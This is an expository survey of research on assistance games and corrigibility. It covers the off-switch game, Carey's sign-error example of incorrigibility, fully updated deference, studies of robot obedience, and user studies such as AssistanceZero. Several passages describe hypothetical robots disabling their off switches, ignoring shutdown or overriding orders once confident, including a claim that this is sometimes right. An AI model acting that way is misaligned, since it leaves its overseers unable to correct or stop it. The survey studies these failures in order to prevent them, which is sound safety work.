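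But this works only if Ines and the robot interpret her actions in the same way. If she makes tea to show that she likes both drinks, and the robot concludes that she prefers tea, it will bring her tea every day. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a game in which the human uses her actions only as messages. The pair can then learn as well as possible, but if the robot decodes the messages differently from how the human encodes them, the result can be arbitrarily bad. A designer who relies on teaching therefore needs to know how people teach.

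### When a robot lets itself be switched off

The best-known argument for keeping the robot uncertain concerns its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

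Suppose Ines's robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that they are keepsakes, in which case it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and Ines always decides correctly, she lets it throw out rubbish but switches it off before it can throw out keepsakes, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Leaving its off switch alone is therefore worth 4 more on average than acting at once.

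In general, a human who decides correctly allows the action only if U is positive. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This incentive can't be negative, because the robot could never do better by choosing before the human reveals what she knows. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game in standard game theory terms. "Nature" first draws U from a known distribution, and only the human sees the result.

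Suppose instead that a copying robot has adopted the average of its candidate utility functions and now values throwing out the box at 2. If it expects Ines to switch it off 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it disables the switch. It treats being switched off as bad luck rather than as evidence about whether its plan was good.

The result also depends on how reliable the human is. The table extends the example to a more confident robot, and to an Ines who decides correctly only 90% of the time.

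| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Acting at once | Waiting, if Ines is always right | Waiting, if she is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

In this example, the robot prefers to wait only while its confidence about the papers is lower than Ines's reliability. At 99% confidence, it would disable the switch to protect her from her own mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes the right behaviour. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

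They also derived a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The slope is how much more likely the human is to allow an action when it becomes slightly better for her. A correction is a decision that overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is the loss corrections would cause if she made them at random, and the first is what the robot gains because she doesn't. The robot has a stronger incentive to wait when it is more uncertain and when the human's decisions respond more to what is good for her.

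Making a robot very uncertain about its teacher's utility may make it safer, but it also makes the robot less useful, because it can't tell which plans are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value of its work, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

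### When the robot's model contains an error

The off-switch result assumes that the robot assigns some probability to the true utility function. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where this assumption fails. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action. But in 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

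The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both higher than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Even if the human got 2 points in all other cases, the average would be −0.6.

Adding an off switch that the robot can choose to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects more from continuing than from stopping. Carey found that hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order does help, because the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot ignores her. She gets 1 point from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

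But this protection disappears if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey considered two ways to remove the robot's reason for doing so:

- **A large reward for shutting down.** The robot no longer avoids the switch, but even a sound robot now prefers shutting down to doing anything useful, so the human gets 0.
- **Compensation for shutting down.** The robot gets exactly the reward it would have expected if it had carried on from the point where the switch works. It then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch is slightly costly. If it can gain even a little by avoiding the switch, for example by using the switch's parts for something else, it will do so.

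One possible reply is to give the robot a broader prior that includes the chance of a sign error. Carey answered that the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would need approximations, which would also have to be free of serious errors. He therefore preferred shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small, verified part of the program working correctly.

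The example shows that uncertainty about θ is no substitute for a working off switch, since an off switch is meant for cases in which everything else has gone wrong. It doesn't show how often sign errors occur, because Carey chose the probabilities and the loss of 50 himself. It also doesn't favour the copying rule, because a copying robot with the same sign error would ignore the human too.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

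Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection that he called the problem of fully updated deference, which applies even without a programming error. The uncertain robot defers to the human because it can learn from her. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer, even if it is still uncertain, and will do what seems best on average. The same happens in the office supplies example, where the robot acts on its average estimate after the learning phase.

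The robot may also have better sources of information than the human's decisions. Ines's robot could disable its off switch, read the papers in the box, and then decide. If reading them shows with certainty whether they are keepsakes, this plan is worth 6 points, while asking Ines is worth 5 if she is right 90% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about U. They noted that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable the switch first and learn afterwards.

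The first of two partial replies is that the human may know facts about the world that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that even a robot with perfect knowledge of her utility function could choose something she knows to be disastrous. For example, Ines may know that the box belongs to her sister. The robot then still has a reason to wait, although this reason also weakens as the robot becomes better informed than she is.

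The other reply is that a fully updated robot with well-founded beliefs does no harm by acting alone, because it overrules Ines only when doing so is better for her on average. This is true by the standard of her utility function, but it assumes the robot has the right model, which Carey doubted. A robot with the wrong model can become just as confident, and once it does, Ines can no longer correct it, so the two objections are much stronger together than separately.

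### When an obedient robot does better

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how obedience declines as a robot learns. In their model, the human orders an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow the order. The robot doesn't know her reward and learns about it from her orders. They measured the benefit of letting the robot decide as

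advantage = E[reward from the robot's action − reward from the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of 0. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that acts on its average estimate of the human's reward does better than one that always obeys, provided that the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct. A robot that acts on this estimate always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational.

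They simulated this with 10 possible actions and 10 features of the reward. As the robot received more orders, its advantage grew and its obedience fell, until it followed only the orders that were best. This drop in obedience is what we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, although here it benefits the human. When the human made more mistakes, the robot's eventual advantage was larger, but the robot took longer to learn from her orders.

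When the robot's model left out some of the features that the human cared about, the robot obeyed less often than it should have. Its advantage could then become negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Suppose the robot doesn't know about the baby, and Ines orders it to shut the kitchen door, which takes an extra minute. Nothing in the robot's model makes the extra minute worthwhile, so it treats the order as a mistake and leaves the door open.

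Including irrelevant features did much less harm than leaving out relevant ones. Robots that considered the extra features obeyed more often than those with the correct model, and they still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Designers who aren't sure whether a feature matters to the human should therefore include it. In his 2021 dissertation, Hadfield-Menell added that a robot with an incomplete model of the human's preferences never stops making avoidable mistakes, no matter how many orders it receives.

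Milli and colleagues also compared ways of estimating the human's reward. One robot chose the reward weights that made her orders so far most probable, without using a prior. It followed her first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate would have done so. Its actions also didn't depend on how reliable it assumed her to be. A wrong assumption about her reliability could mislead the robot that would be best with a correct model, so the less sophisticated robot was safer in this case.

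That robot's behaviour is the basis of a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. If the answer is often no, the model probably leaves out things the human cares about, and the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, this made robots with missing features more useful and didn't harm those with complete models.

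The test would probably detect the problem with the baby if Ines gives a revealing order early on. It might not detect other kinds of error, and Carey argued that a system that guards against only some errors will still resist correction when it makes the others. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

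### Tests of interactive designs

An early test with real people used the scout game, in which a commander accepts or rejects the scouts' proposals. For *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), Yuan, Gao and colleagues recruited 135 people to act as commanders and assigned each a set of weights for the four goals. The scouts assumed that the commander was trying to teach them, so they considered both whether an answer fitted a given set of weights and why the commander had chosen it over the other possible answers.

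All the scouts learned in the same way, but three groups of 45 people received different amounts of explanation from them. One group saw only the proposals. Another also saw a short reason for each proposal, such as that it saved time. The third saw the drawbacks too, and how the scouts' estimates of the weights were changing. The researchers scored how well the scouts' ranking of the goals matched the commander's, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. The score was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones.

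The scouts' learning didn't differ significantly between short and full explanations. But full explanations gave the commanders a more accurate idea of what the scouts believed about the weights, while commanders who saw only the proposals didn't improve at this during the game. Yuan and colleagues found no difference in how much the groups trusted the scouts. The study is good evidence that people teach better when they can see what a robot has understood. It doesn't compare the assistance design with the copying rule, since every group used the same learning method.

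Early assistance games were very small, usually with about ten possible rewards or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human can see the plan of the house, but the assistant can't. Both gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either one does so incorrectly.

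A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly in this game. Most of its early block placements were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting by using a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next actions, then using these predictions to simulate the results of different moves before choosing one. With a simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm.

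Laidlaw and colleagues then compared it with assistants trained by imitation, using a simulated builder that closely matched how fast real people build.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts and makes the builder's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
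| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also preferred AssistanceZero to an assistant that imitated an expert. After a practice round, each player built the same house four times in random order: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

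This is the strongest evidence so far that a robot can remain uncertain about a complicated goal and still be useful, but the comparison has limits. The imitator's training included only nine building sessions with an expert assistant, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't include an assistant trained on people's ratings, because that method was hard to apply to the game. They also didn't test a robot that infers the goal once and then adopts it. During training, the simulated builder followed a fixed policy, so AssistanceZero learned how best to respond to a person, but it and the builder didn't develop a way of teaching together.

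To teach a robot well, a human needs some idea of what it already believes. Earlier methods often assumed that the human simply knows this. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026), a simulated human works it out from the robot's actions. The algorithm keeps 100 guesses about the robot's current beliefs and, after each action, gives more weight to the guesses that would have made that action likely. The simulated human then chooses its own actions partly for how they would change the robot's beliefs.

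The method was tested in a cooking game, where the robot has to infer which dish the human wants to make, and in a grid, where it has to infer which places she likes. It was compared with three other algorithms: one that assumes the human is perfectly rational, one that allows for her mistakes but not for her estimate of the robot's beliefs, and one that infers rewards for several agents without an explicit model of the human. In the two larger versions of the cooking game, with 8 and 10 possible dishes, the new method earned the highest average reward. Each result was an average of ten runs.

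Li and colleagues also varied how reliably the human chose good actions by changing β in the noisily rational model. With β = 10, the human's idea of the robot's beliefs matched the robot's actual beliefs after about 80 steps. This took 140 steps with β = 5 and 260 with β = 1, and with β = 0.5 the two never matched. But the robot ended up with a better estimate of what the human wanted at β = 5 than at β = 10. Li and colleagues suggested that a highly rational human produces less instructive actions. They also concluded that a human can know exactly what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong about her. Their simulated human always chose according to the formula the robot assumed, so the results don't show whether the method would work with a person who chooses differently.
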